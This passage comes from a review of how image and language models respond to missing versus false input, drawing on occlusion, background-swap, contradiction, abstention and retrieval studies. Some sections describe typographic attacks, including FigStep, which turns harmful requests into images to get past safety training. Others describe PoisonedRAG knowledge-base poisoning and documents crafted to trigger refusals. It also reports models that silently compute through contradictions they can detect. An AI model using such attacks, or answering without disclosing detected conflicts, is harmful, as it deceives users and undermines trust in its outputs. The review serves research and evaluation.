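To separate the effect of searching from the effect of false content, we need an attacker who can hide parts of the image but not choose what appears there. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with plain white bars, each 24 pixels long and 2 pixels wide. The attack uses only the network's confidence scores. It tries 25 random bars, keeps the one that most reduces confidence in the right answer, and repeats. Once the bars cover about 2% of the image (about 20 bars on a 224-pixel image), it starts replacing old bars with better ones.

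With up to 10,000 trials per image, white bars changed ResNet-50's answer on 95.2% of images and ViT-B's on 91.4%. When the search also picked random colours, these figures rose to 98.4% and 95.2%. So the attack can succeed nearly as often by only varying where identical bars are placed. The coloured bars changed the answer on every image for two versions of ResNet-50 whose training had included adversarial examples.

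In Malik and colleagues' test, blanking 10% of the image in random 16-pixel squares lowered ViT-B's accuracy only from 97.5% to 96.9%. An attacker who was free to search lowered it by more than ninety points while covering a fifth as much of the image. This suggests that the search explains a large part of the familiar difference in damage between blanking half an image and attacking a few patches.

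I wouldn't treat white bars as pure absence, however.

A thin bright line has edges, and a network may respond to it as it would to a wire or a scratch. The 2% is an average over the images in a batch, so the bars can cover more than that on images that are harder to attack. When the researchers photographed the altered images with a phone, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 46%.

Position matters less when the attacker can try only one position instead of thousands. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) varied only the position of ready-made adversarial patches. A patch 10 pixels wide fooled a ResNet-18 on 18% of images when placed at random, and on 27% when placed using a map of the objects in the picture.

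Many papers use a similar rule of thumb to choose what to remove. Naseer and colleagues also blanked the patches with the most foreground information, and the transformers again held up better than ResNet-50. *CODI* (2026) removes the patches that receive the most attention. Such tests are harder than random blanking, but they don't check which removal would change the answer, so they can miss the worst one. *OccRob* (2023) instead uses an automated solver to verify whether a given kind of occlusion can change a network's answer. In one of its examples, occlusion changes the network's classification of a traffic sign to a 30 km/h limit.

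### Changing the background

Background experiments come closer to isolating content. The experimenter keeps the object and either removes its surroundings or replaces them with part of another real photograph, without tuning any pixels. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. They cut out each object and placed it on black or on the background of another image, taken from the same class, a random class or a fixed wrong class.

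The table shows the accuracy of three networks. The first two learned from ordinary photographs, and the third from objects on random backgrounds.

| Background | Large set of ordinary photographs | Smaller set of ordinary photographs | Smaller set, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| From the same class | 89.9% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Black | 84.1% | 63.2% | 74.9% |
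| From a random class | 75.6% | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| From a fixed wrong class | 71.2% | 48.8% | 71.1% |

The two networks with ordinary training are most accurate with a supportive background, less accurate with no background, and least accurate with a background that points to the wrong class. A weighted vote would produce the same order. A random background points to the wrong class about eight times in nine, and accuracy is only slightly higher than in the worst case. With the large training set, removing the background lowers accuracy by 12 points and replacing it with a wrong one lowers it by 25. The match with the coding argument's factor of two is almost exact but probably a coincidence, because the ratio is only 1.6 for the second network and points of accuracy don't measure evidence in the way that log-odds do.

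Cutting and pasting an object lowers the first network's accuracy by 6 points even when the new background comes from the right class, perhaps because of rough edges around the object. A random background lowers accuracy by a further 14 points, which is a better estimate of the harm from the background's class alone.

These figures are averages over backgrounds that were not chosen for their effect. When Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, they found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background could make the network label up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. In unaltered photographs, backgrounds mostly help. The second network needed the background to classify 35% of the images correctly, and the background misled it on only about 3%.

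Training on random backgrounds nearly removes the effect. The third network's accuracy stays between 71% and 75% whatever the background. On original photographs, though, it is 13 percentage points less accurate than the network trained on the same number of ordinary photographs. It has learned to ignore the background, which is sometimes misleading, so it doesn't benefit in the many cases where the background would help identify the object.

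Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced these few categories of background with a continuous scale. They built their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, by erasing the original object from each scene and pasting in a new one. They measured the distance between the two objects' classes by comparing how ten trained classifiers represent each class, so a hen is close to other birds. They then tested 35 models on about 950,000 of these composites.

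The models were about 12 to 16 points less accurate on objects against a plain black, white or noise background than on the original photographs. When the objects were pasted into other scenes, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower with the most dissimilar backgrounds than with the most similar. These two drops have different baselines, so their similar size doesn't show that a missing background and a misleading one do equal harm. The first is measured from intact photographs, while the second is measured from objects that the researchers had already resized and pasted into scenes from a related but different class. The second therefore leaves out the accuracy lost to the pasting and to a slightly wrong background, and we can't tell how large those losses are.

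The decline looks real. All 35 models still show it after allowing for the position and size of the objects and for the difficulty of particular scenes and cut-outs, though the average fall shrinks from 14.5 to 9.9 points. But the decline depends on measuring distance as classifiers do, and distances based on a dictionary of word meanings give a different curve. Accuracy also rises with distance for a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones.

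Bersch and colleagues then examined one vision transformer, ViT-B, to find where information about the object is lost. The network's answer is computed from a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches. They checked which class each patch's own vector would predict. In some of the network's errors, which they call "found-but-lost", many of the patch vectors predicted the correct class. That class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, and typically came second. In the last layer, the patch vectors moved further towards the correct class while the class token moved away from it.

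Many of these errors can be corrected with a simple rule, which picks the runner-up when the top two classes are nearly tied and the patches that support the runner-up form a tight cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but this may be an overestimate because the researchers chose the rule's settings on the same images. Found-but-lost cases explain only a small part of the decline with distance. Most of the decline comes from images where few patches identify the object at all. The background may still cause these failures, since attention mixes information between patches in every layer.

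### Misleading words in the picture

An attacker can mislead a model with a written label, without searching for damaging pixels. *QuISE* (2026) traces research on this to a 2021 study of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The study showed that a label with the wrong word could override what the picture showed. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and it also works on newer models that answer questions about images.

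SCAM is the largest collection of real photographs for testing models on misleading text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that such text lowered accuracy by 26% on average across 99 vision-language models, and that text added by computer had much the same effect as handwriting. The paper itself uses printed stickers against a household robot that picks up objects. A word means the same thing to any model that can read it, whereas Gu and colleagues' adversarial patches hardly ever work on another image or network.

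Attackers can still improve on a plain label. SceneTAP uses a language model to choose wording that suits the scene and a place where it will look natural, and it has fooled leading models in physical settings. Text in an image can also give a model instructions instead of a false fact. FigStep, another attack *QuISE* describes, turns a harmful request into a picture of the words, which gets it past safety training that deals with typed text.

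## Do language models stop at a missing fact and compute through a contradictory one?

A language model can decline to answer, whereas an image classifier has to pick a label however damaged the picture is. Experiments with damaged text can therefore measure both whether the model still answers correctly and whether it reports the damage.

### Missing and contradictory facts in tax cases

Sadowski and Chudziak tested missing and contradictory facts on the same set of problems, 91 short American tax cases that each have one correct answer. They made 78 versions with a gap by removing a number that the calculation needs, such as a salary, and 108 with a contradiction by adding one sentence that negates a stated fact about marital status, filing status or dependents. The added sentence is unhedged and at least one sentence away from the fact it contradicts. They then reviewed every case by hand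 and removed those without a genuine conflict, such as a widow described as "not married".

Each of six models received the statute, the case and the question, and had to return either a dollar amount or null. In one case, Alice and Bob filed both jointly and separately, and GPT-5 mini returned \$6,621, the correct tax for separate filing. A joint return has its own rates, so the model had in effect chosen separate filing, but the dollar amount alone didn't show that there had been a choice.

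The table gives averages over three runs. Accuracy on the intact cases uses the same 10% tolerance as answer preservation.

| Model | Correct on intact cases | Abstains when a number is missing | Abstains on a contradiction | Gives the intact answer on a contradiction | Flags the contradiction when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
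| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

The four accurate models abstained on 27% to 92% of the gaps but on at most 15% of the contradictions. On 63% to 76% of the contradictions, they gave the same answer as for the intact case. They failed because their output didn't mention the conflict, so a person or program that receives the \$6,621 has no reason to ask Alice how she filed. Measuring only answer preservation would miss this failure and make the models look tolerant of contradictions. The output format is partly responsible, because a single number leaves no room for a caveat.

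GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were usually wrong even on intact cases, perhaps because they answered without first reasoning step by step. We therefore can't learn much from whether they kept a correct answer when a case was altered.

The models almost never gave the intact answer when a number was missing (at most 1.3% of the time). Sadowski and Chudziak count this as part of the contrast, but a model can hardly reproduce a tax bill without knowing the income. Abstention is a fairer comparison, and Qwen3.7-Plus's abstention rates differed only slightly, 27% against 15%. The model often answered \$0 when a number was missing, which is no safer than any other unsupported number.

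The study also has a confound, which Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge. They removed numbers but contradicted categories, so the difference could come from the type of fact instead of the type of damage. They chose this pairing because a reader can often infer a missing filing status from the rest of the case, and two different salaries look like a correction or an approximation. They suggest that a missing fact leaves a step of the calculation without an input, while a contradiction leaves every step with one. That would explain the results, but the experiment can't rule out the type of fact as the cause.

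### Asking the model to check the input

In a separate call, Sadowski and Chudziak gave the same models the same cases and asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The accurate models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, which had computed Alice's tax without flagging the contradiction, identified her two filing statuses as the problem. So these models can usually detect the conflict, but they don't report it when their task is to calculate.

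Detection varied with the type of contradiction. The accurate models caught 95% to 97% of conflicts over filing status, 78% to 83% of those over marital status, and only 30% to 59% of those over dependents. Some of the misses over dependents are defensible, because a taxpayer can have a child and no dependents if the family doesn't meet certain tests.

The check is no use for finding gaps, because across the six models it labelled 80% of the intact cases "missing", usually citing details a strict reader might want, such as the taxpayer's age. Sadowski and Chudziak used the check to build a "contradiction gate", which replaces the model's answer with null only when the check reports a contradiction. They left out the "missing" label because the models already abstain on gaps while solving, and acting on both labels would have mixed the two effects. With this one extra call, the six models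 abstained on 71% to 83% of the contradictions, and the accurate models now gave the intact answer on only 11% to 15%.

The gate also blocks some correct answers. On intact cases, it wrongly flagged up to 5.5%, which lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 4.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.4 or less for the others. For GPT-5 mini, the gate raised abstention on contradictory cases by 76 points. If an unreported contradiction and a lost correct answer are equally bad, the gate does more good than harm for that model when more than about 6% of cases contain a contradiction.

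Using the extra computation to solve the case again works less well. Sadowski and Chudziak compared each accurate model's three answers and treated disagreement as a warning. This caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 3% to 14% of the intact cases. A model that settles the conflict the same way each time produces three matching answers, so agreement is weak evidence that the case is intact. But four of the six models ran at temperature 0, at which a model picks the most probable token at each step, so its answers vary little between runs. Repeated solving might do better with more randomness, which they didn't test.

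A similar difference between solving and checking appears when the evidence is in a picture. In *Beyond Blind Compliance*, Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026) wrote 1,600 unanswerable questions about images of text. Some depended on illegible text or a missing quantity, and others contradicted the image. GPT-5 recognised 15% of these questions unprompted and 84% when told to check first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model without that instruction, recognised 50%. Telling models to check often made them refuse more of the 200 valid questions too, though a milder instruction, to verify only if needed, reduced this effect in the models tested with it. These totals combine gaps with contradictions, so they don't show which kind benefits more from checking.

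### Premises a model can use

Madiraju avoids the tax study's confound by leaving the same fact out of a school arithmetic problem and varying only the invented premise added to it. In one problem, Jones has 14 items and the text gives no price. If the question begins "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asks for the total in dollars, the model replies that it can't work out the total because the problem has no financial information. If the question instead begins "Given that Jones sells each of them for \$3", the same model answers \$42 without comment. The original problem supports neither premise, but only the second lets the model calculate a total.

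Madiraju tested four small models on 150 problems per condition. The table shows the results when the premise concerned a person in the problem. A reply can count in both measures, since it may point out the gap and still give an answer.

| Model | Flags the gap, useless premise | Flags the gap, usable premise | Answers, useless premise | Answers, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
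| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Premises about a person who wasn't in the problem showed the same pattern, and those with a usable number lowered the flagging rate by 8 to 23 points. The effect on flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family but didn't disappear. All four models still flagged the gap in about half or more of the cases with a usable premise.

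As Madiraju acknowledges, the models may only be reasoning conditionally, since \$42 is correct if each item costs \$3. Nobody told them to reject premises the problem didn't support, so the experiment shows what models do by default. This default matters most when the premise comes from a search engine or another program rather than from a user who is entitled to make assumptions.

In a few replies to reading tasks, the models went beyond conditional reasoning and attributed the invented premise to the passage, claiming, for example, that it recorded a number of charters that it never mentioned.

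A better reply would say how the answer depends on the missing fact. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts replies to problems with missing premises into five kinds: silent invention, an openly stated assumption, abstention, a conditional answer, and a request for the missing fact. It ranks asking and conditional answers above merely abstaining. By that standard, the best reply about Alice might give two tax bills, one for each filing status, but the tax study's format didn't allow that.

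Madiraju also compared questions that ask about a missing fact ("how many settlements did the Normans control?") with questions that assert it ("given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements"). On arithmetic problems, all three models tested flagged the missing fact less often when the question asserted it. On questions about Wikipedia passages, Gemma-4-E2B's flagging rate fell from 95% to 53%, but the two Qwen models' rates were at least 94% in both conditions. Madiraju calls the Qwen results uninformative because the rates were already near the maximum. I think they count against the effect, since Gemma's rate also started near the maximum and still fell.

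### Deleted and corrupted working

The conditional-reasoning objection doesn't apply to another of Madiraju's experiments, which changes the solution steps instead of the question. Gemma-4-E2B received a chain of reasoning in which one intermediate value was either missing or wrong. In either case, the model could have recalculated the value from the problem.

| Position of the damaged value | Correct answer after deletion | Correct answer after corruption |
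|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

Deleting a late value did almost no harm, but corrupting one made the model answer wrongly about two-thirds of the time. The model flagged only 34% of the corrupted values. The evidence comes from one small model, but the comparison is clean, and the result resembles the familiar one from images.

Contradiction can also do less harm than deletion. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o supporting text for questions and damaged that text in several ways. They used 200 science questions, 200 trivia questions and 200 school arithmetic problems, with the worked solution as the evidence for each arithmetic problem.

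| Text supplied | Science | Trivia | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 94% | 24% |
| All the true sentences | 91.5% | 96% | 97% |
| About half the true sentences | 82% | 94.5% | 77.4% |
| All the true sentences, plus reversed versions of half | 90.5% | 95.5% | 96% |
| Reversed sentences only | 67.5% | 86% | 16.5% |

On science and arithmetic, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 did much better when reversed sentences were added to the true ones than when true sentences were deleted. If every sentence counted equally, deleting five of ten true sentences would have the same effect as adding five reversed ones, since either change leaves five more true sentences than false ones. The models probably did worse with deletion because it can remove the only sentence that contains the answer, while an added contradiction leaves that sentence in place. False text was worse than no text only when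 it replaced all of the true text.

On the science questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 98.6% with the true text, 97.7% with the reversed sentences added and 94.8% with half the text missing. As in the tax cases, its answer usually stayed the same when the text contained a contradiction, and its output showed little sign that it had detected one.

### Conflicts in spreadsheets

The tax cases are only a few sentences long, whereas *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice damage in spreadsheets and other data files, which the models analyse by writing and running code. In about 1,200 tasks, the researchers made the question unanswerable by deleting something necessary, such as a column or a file, or by introducing a conflict. Some conflicts were two values for the same fact, and others were two columns with the same heading but different meanings.

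A model scored 1 for declining with the right reason, 0.5 for noticing the problem but answering anyway, and 0 otherwise. Across eight models, the average score was 16.49% for deletions and 0.46% for conflicts. No model averaged more than 1.54% on conflicts. The conflicting values here can be numbers, so the contrast in the tax study probably isn't just due to the difference between numbers and categories.

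Part of the explanation may be that a program stops with an error when it refers to a deleted column, but runs normally when it averages a column containing two versions of the same record. The files averaged more than 1,500 rows, so a model could easily compute a result without displaying the conflicting entries. Shi and colleagues describe a general tendency for models to keep following any analysis that runs. In 74.8% of the failures they inspected, the model gave an unsupported answer without mentioning a problem.

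The low score for deletions shows that the models mostly didn't stop at a missing fact either. Even the best, GPT-5.5, averaged only 24.21% over all the damaged tasks. Shi and colleagues found that warning models about such damage raised their scores, but they stayed low. In the tax study, models answered null more readily, possibly because the instructions offered it as an answer.

The benchmark also includes changes that leave the correct answer the same. For all eight models, the most damaging of these was adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations, which the models had trouble leaving out.

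### How often models answer when they shouldn't

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. On average, the models abstained on 43% to 71% of the questions where they should have. They did almost perfectly on one set that includes unknowable facts, such as future events, but almost never abstained on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details. Those medical questions were multiple-choice, which may have encouraged the models to pick an answer.

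Kirichenko and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, abstained on 69% of questions with missing context and 53% of those with a false premise. The order is the same as in the tax study, but the two groups here contain different questions, so this is weak evidence.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, while a version trained for reasoning abstained on 46%. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the rate fell from 71% to 43%. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. A system prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models better at abstaining.

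Prompts don't always help. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before replying, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The contradiction gate also requires a label, but in a separate call and from much stronger models, so we can't tell which difference explains the opposite results.

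### The newest models

The AbstentionBench models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer models do far better on contradictions. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 difficult mechanics problems, each made impossible by a single change. In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but not hold it down. The loads must lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. The prompt didn't warn that problems might be flawed, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

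Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain these differences, because GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the 25 ordinary problems than Claude Opus 4.8 (16 versus 19) but rejected more of the impossible ones (28 versus 7).

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected version and still marked the original "solved", so software that reads only the status would miss the flaw. In the beam problem, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside and calculated the lift.

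Yang and Wang count such a reply as a miss, but AbstentionBench would count it as an abstention, because its rules accept an answer that points out a false assumption and corrects it. Rates from the two studies therefore aren't comparable.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 did worse on 20 simpler impossible problems, failing to reject the problem in 23 of 60 replies. Only 11 of those 23 replies stated the flaw, so these models still sometimes compute through a contradiction without saying so. Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider with a reply format that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for an explanation. Three of the models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

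Recent models can be much worse at noticing an absence. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with an option to abstain. Replacing the correct answer to each question with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 63% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and from 36% to 47% for Fable 5.1, so both often abstained even when the correct answer was there.

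GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every impossible mechanics problem, but it abstained on only 2.1% of the Arctic questions that had no correct option, and on 0.2% of those that had one. A model can detect an impossible gauge reading by calculation, but it has to know the right answer to notice that the right option is missing. Ignorance probably doesn't fully explain the low abstention rate, though. Its published scores imply that GPT-5.6 Sol chose the correct option about 58% of the time when there was one, which is far above chance. When that option was gone, it still picked one of the four wrong answers about 98% of the time.

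## Is a false document worse for a retrieval system than no document?

If a retrieval system's language model can answer a question correctly without documents, a false document usually does more harm than no document. This may not hold when an altered document still contains useful facts, or when the prompt stops the model from using what it learned in training.

### Right, wrong and missing documents

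*HealthContradict* tests models on the same biomedical questions with and without documents. MEDITRON3-8B, a small language model adapted for medicine, answered 82.4% correctly with no document, 91.1% with a correct one and 60.8% with an incorrect one. When the input contained both a correct and an incorrect document, every model did worse than with no documents.

MEDITRON3-8B's score fell 21.6 points with the false document and rose only 8.7 with the true one, but the model already answered most questions correctly without either, so its score had much more room to fall than to rise. On net, the true document removed about half of its errors, while the false one removed about a quarter of its correct answers.

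In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) found larger losses in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The documents support the correct answer in three of their question sets and a false answer in the other three. One of the misleading sets, NQ-Swap, consists of real passages in which another name replaces the answer. For example, a passage about Everest might call Fuji the highest mountain. The prompt warned the models that the documents might be misleading and told them to prefer the factually correct answer. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

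| Question set | Answer the documents support | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | Correct | 37.2% | 74.2% |
| TriviaQA | Correct | 65.6% | 90.2% |
| SQuAD | Correct | 31.2% | 94.2% |
| ConflictBank | False | 61.2% | 12.0% |
| NQ-Swap | False | 91.5% | 42.0% |
| CounterFact | False | 92.8% | 36.0% |

All five models lost accuracy on all three misleading sets, by 19.5 to 74.6 points. On average, they repeated the document's false answer 57.9% of the time and gave the correct one 25.8% of the time. The models could have answered many of these questions without documents, but they often followed the documents despite the warning. Each row of the table compares the same questions with and without documents, but different rows use different questions, so we can't use the table to judge whether true documents help more than false ones harm.

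Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, avoid that problem with a benchmark called GRACE, which keeps the question fixed and changes only the context. The context is a set of linked facts from the Wikidata database, and it has four versions. The first is correct, the second omits the fact that leads to the answer, the third replaces that fact with a false one, and the fourth includes both the true and false facts. A system's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero.

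Without any context, the model Qwen3.5-35B was right about as often as it was wrong (43.4% against 44.6%), for a score of about −1. With a false fact in the context, its score fell to −63.9, although it was told in the prompt that neither the context nor its own knowledge was automatically authoritative. Methods that follow the context scored 64 to 72 when the context was right.

We can also estimate the effect of a missing fact for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model. It scored 55.7 with the right context, −19.1 with the wrong one, and 27.5 on average across four equally common conditions. The other two conditions, a right context with a false fact added and a context with the fact missing, must therefore average about 37. If adding a false fact to a right context doesn't raise the score, the model must have scored at least 17.7 with the fact missing, well above the −19.1 it scored with the wrong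 context.

When Llama could answer a question without context, adding a false context usually made it abstain rather than give a wrong answer. It abstained in about two-thirds of these cases, answered wrongly in 19.9%, and answered correctly in 12.0%.

An altered document can also be better than no document. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* It answered 44.7% correctly without documents, 63.0% with altered documents and 84.9% with the originals. The alterations often changed one claim and left other evidence for the answer in place, as the added contradictions did in Kim and colleagues' tests. And since Gemini answered fewer than half of the questions correctly without documents, there were fewer correct answers that a false document could turn wrong.

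Chen and colleagues also ran a harsher test in which the only document supplied with each question stated a common misconception, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Gemini answered 15.0% of 500 such questions correctly. They didn't ask these questions without a document, so we don't know how much of the failure the documents caused.

### When the prompt forbids the model to use its memory

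Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found that true but irrelevant passages can be worse for accuracy than false ones. The model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, received three passages for each of 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known things such as the Eiffel Tower.

| Input | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
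| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The model abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages, even though it could answer most of the questions from memory. It abstained because the prompt instructed it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The irrelevant passages didn't settle the questions, so abstaining was the correct response under the prompt, and Joren and colleagues' sufficiency rule also recommends it. The same instruction explains why the model did slightly worse with ordinary retrieval than with none. For example, it answered that Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when the search had failed to find a useful one.

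As Fasolino points out, the condition without passages isn't strictly matched to the other two. Its prompt instructed the model to use its own knowledge, because an instruction to answer only from the context can't be followed without any context. The difference between 83.7% and 0% therefore reflects a change in instructions as well as evidence. A fairer comparison would supply the irrelevant passages and still let the model use its own knowledge.

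Fasolino then made some of the retrieved passages false by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting the word "never". The fooled rate is the share of previously correct answers that were no longer correct, including those that became abstentions. Adoption means the reply contained the false detail.

| Passages altered | Fooled | Adopted the false detail | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
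| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The system preserved 28% of its correct answers when all three passages were altered and none when they were irrelevant. However, only the altered passages led it to give false answers.

Abstaining didn't reliably show that the model had rejected the falsehood, because the model also declined to answer in 57.6% of the replies that repeated a false detail. The rows also contain different mixes of questions, because the editing rules could alter only passages with something to change, and numbers were often absent. Even in the row with no alterations, the model abstained 31.3% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the full set of questions, so part of the trend may come from the questions themselves.

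### Misleading posts from the web

Researchers made most of these false documents by editing true ones or by having a language model write them. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used real Reddit posts instead. Its benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates. Professional fact-checkers had rated the claims, and the researchers simplified those ratings to true or false. The prompts told the models that the posts might be unrelated or incorrect.

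| Posts supplied | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | o4-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 74.5% | 70.0% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| One from an ordinary search | 64.8% | 70.1% | 66.9% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Five from an ordinary search | 65.9% | 68.6% | 57.8% | 63.1% | 61.4% |
| Only misleading posts | 46.0% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 33.4% | 36.8% |

Ordinary searches did much less harm than a deliberate selection of misleading posts, but they still made all eight models in the study less accurate than they were without a search. The search returned a misleading post for 21% of claims when it retrieved one post, and at least one misleading post for 45% when it retrieved five.

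The last row is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict from that post alone, so they selected posts that had already fooled a language model. Other models agreed fairly well with the labels, and the posts hurt GPT-4o less than most models, which suggests that they don't exploit a weakness peculiar to GPT-4. But only 30% of the claims have a misleading post, and those claims may be harder even without documents.

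Irrelevance probably does some of the harm here too. When the models received posts of every kind, of which 72.5% were unrelated to the verdict, their accuracy was only 50% to 61%. (A reply that was neither "true" nor "false" counted as an error, so some of these errors may have been attempts to abstain.)

### Crude and persuasive falsehoods

Pham and Tran recount that in May 2024 a search engine told users to put glue in pizza sauce and eat one rock a day, based on a forum joke and a satirical article. Some models easily reject such crude falsehoods when asked to judge their credibility, but do much worse with false evidence that reads like competent journalism.

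Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, measured this difference with a benchmark called MisBelief. They had GPT-4.1 distort real news stories into false claims and write evidence to support the claims. In some conditions, GPT-4.1 then revised the evidence to remove anything that contradicted well-known facts. Other models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The table gives GPT-5's average ratings.

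| Evidence supplied | Claims that are plainly false | Claims that subtly distort a story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| First draft | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| After one revision | 2.39 | 3.57 |
| After three revisions | 2.86 | 3.91 |

The crude drafts slightly lowered GPT-5's belief in the subtle claims, while the revised evidence doubled it. So a test that uses only crude falsehoods can make a model look much more resistant than it is. In one model, Qwen-turbo, reasoning before answering raised average belief in the subtle claims from 3.36 to 4.05, perhaps because the model reasoned from the false premises instead of checking them.

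These ratings may be rational. Human experts also found the revised evidence credible, rating it 3.79 out of 5 on average, and a model may have no knowledge of a minor news story that would contradict it. The ratings also don't measure the accuracy of answers. But the change in belief did affect advice. In a further test with 800 requests for guidance, false evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions, often from cautious ones to potentially harmful ones.

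An absurd false document can still mislead a model that has to answer a question. GRACE happens to use George Washington as the false answer in 101 of its 675 false contexts, including one that makes him a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Qwen3.5-35B scored −73.3 on these questions and −61.7 on the other false contexts, so the absurdity didn't help it. The reason is probably the same as in the tax cases, where models calculated an answer despite contradictions they could detect in a separate check. In MisBelief, models judge whether a claim is credible, whereas in GRACE they have to answer a question and notice the problem unprompted.

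Models respond to a falsehood's apparent source as well as its wording. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) introduces MedMisBench, a benchmark that varies the content and source of misleading medical context separately. It tests whether a model keeps to the correct judgement when fabricated claims surround a question. An earlier study tested instead whether models accept false medical statements and recognise the fallacies that accompany them. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that 20 models, tested with more than three million queries, trusted medical falsehoods more when they seemed to come from doctors than from social media. Trusting doctors more is sensible when the attribution is genuine, but anyone who writes a false document can also invent its source.

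Zou and colleagues had already shown in PoisonedRAG that an attacker can exploit this reliance. As Fasolino describes it, they added a few crafted passages to a knowledge base and made the system give answers they had chosen. Such an attack works only if the system retrieves the passages and the model then uses them in its answer. Later experiments tested only the second step, and the models did not always use the false passages. In Fasolino's tests, no more than about a quarter of replies contained the false detail, while the models in Jin and colleagues' study repeated the false answer more than half the time. The instructions probably explain much of that difference, since Fasolino's prompt offered a way to decline. An attacker can exploit that option too, with documents meant to cause refusals. Xiang and colleagues responded to poisoning with RobustRAG, a defence that can guarantee some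 answers against a limited number of false passages.

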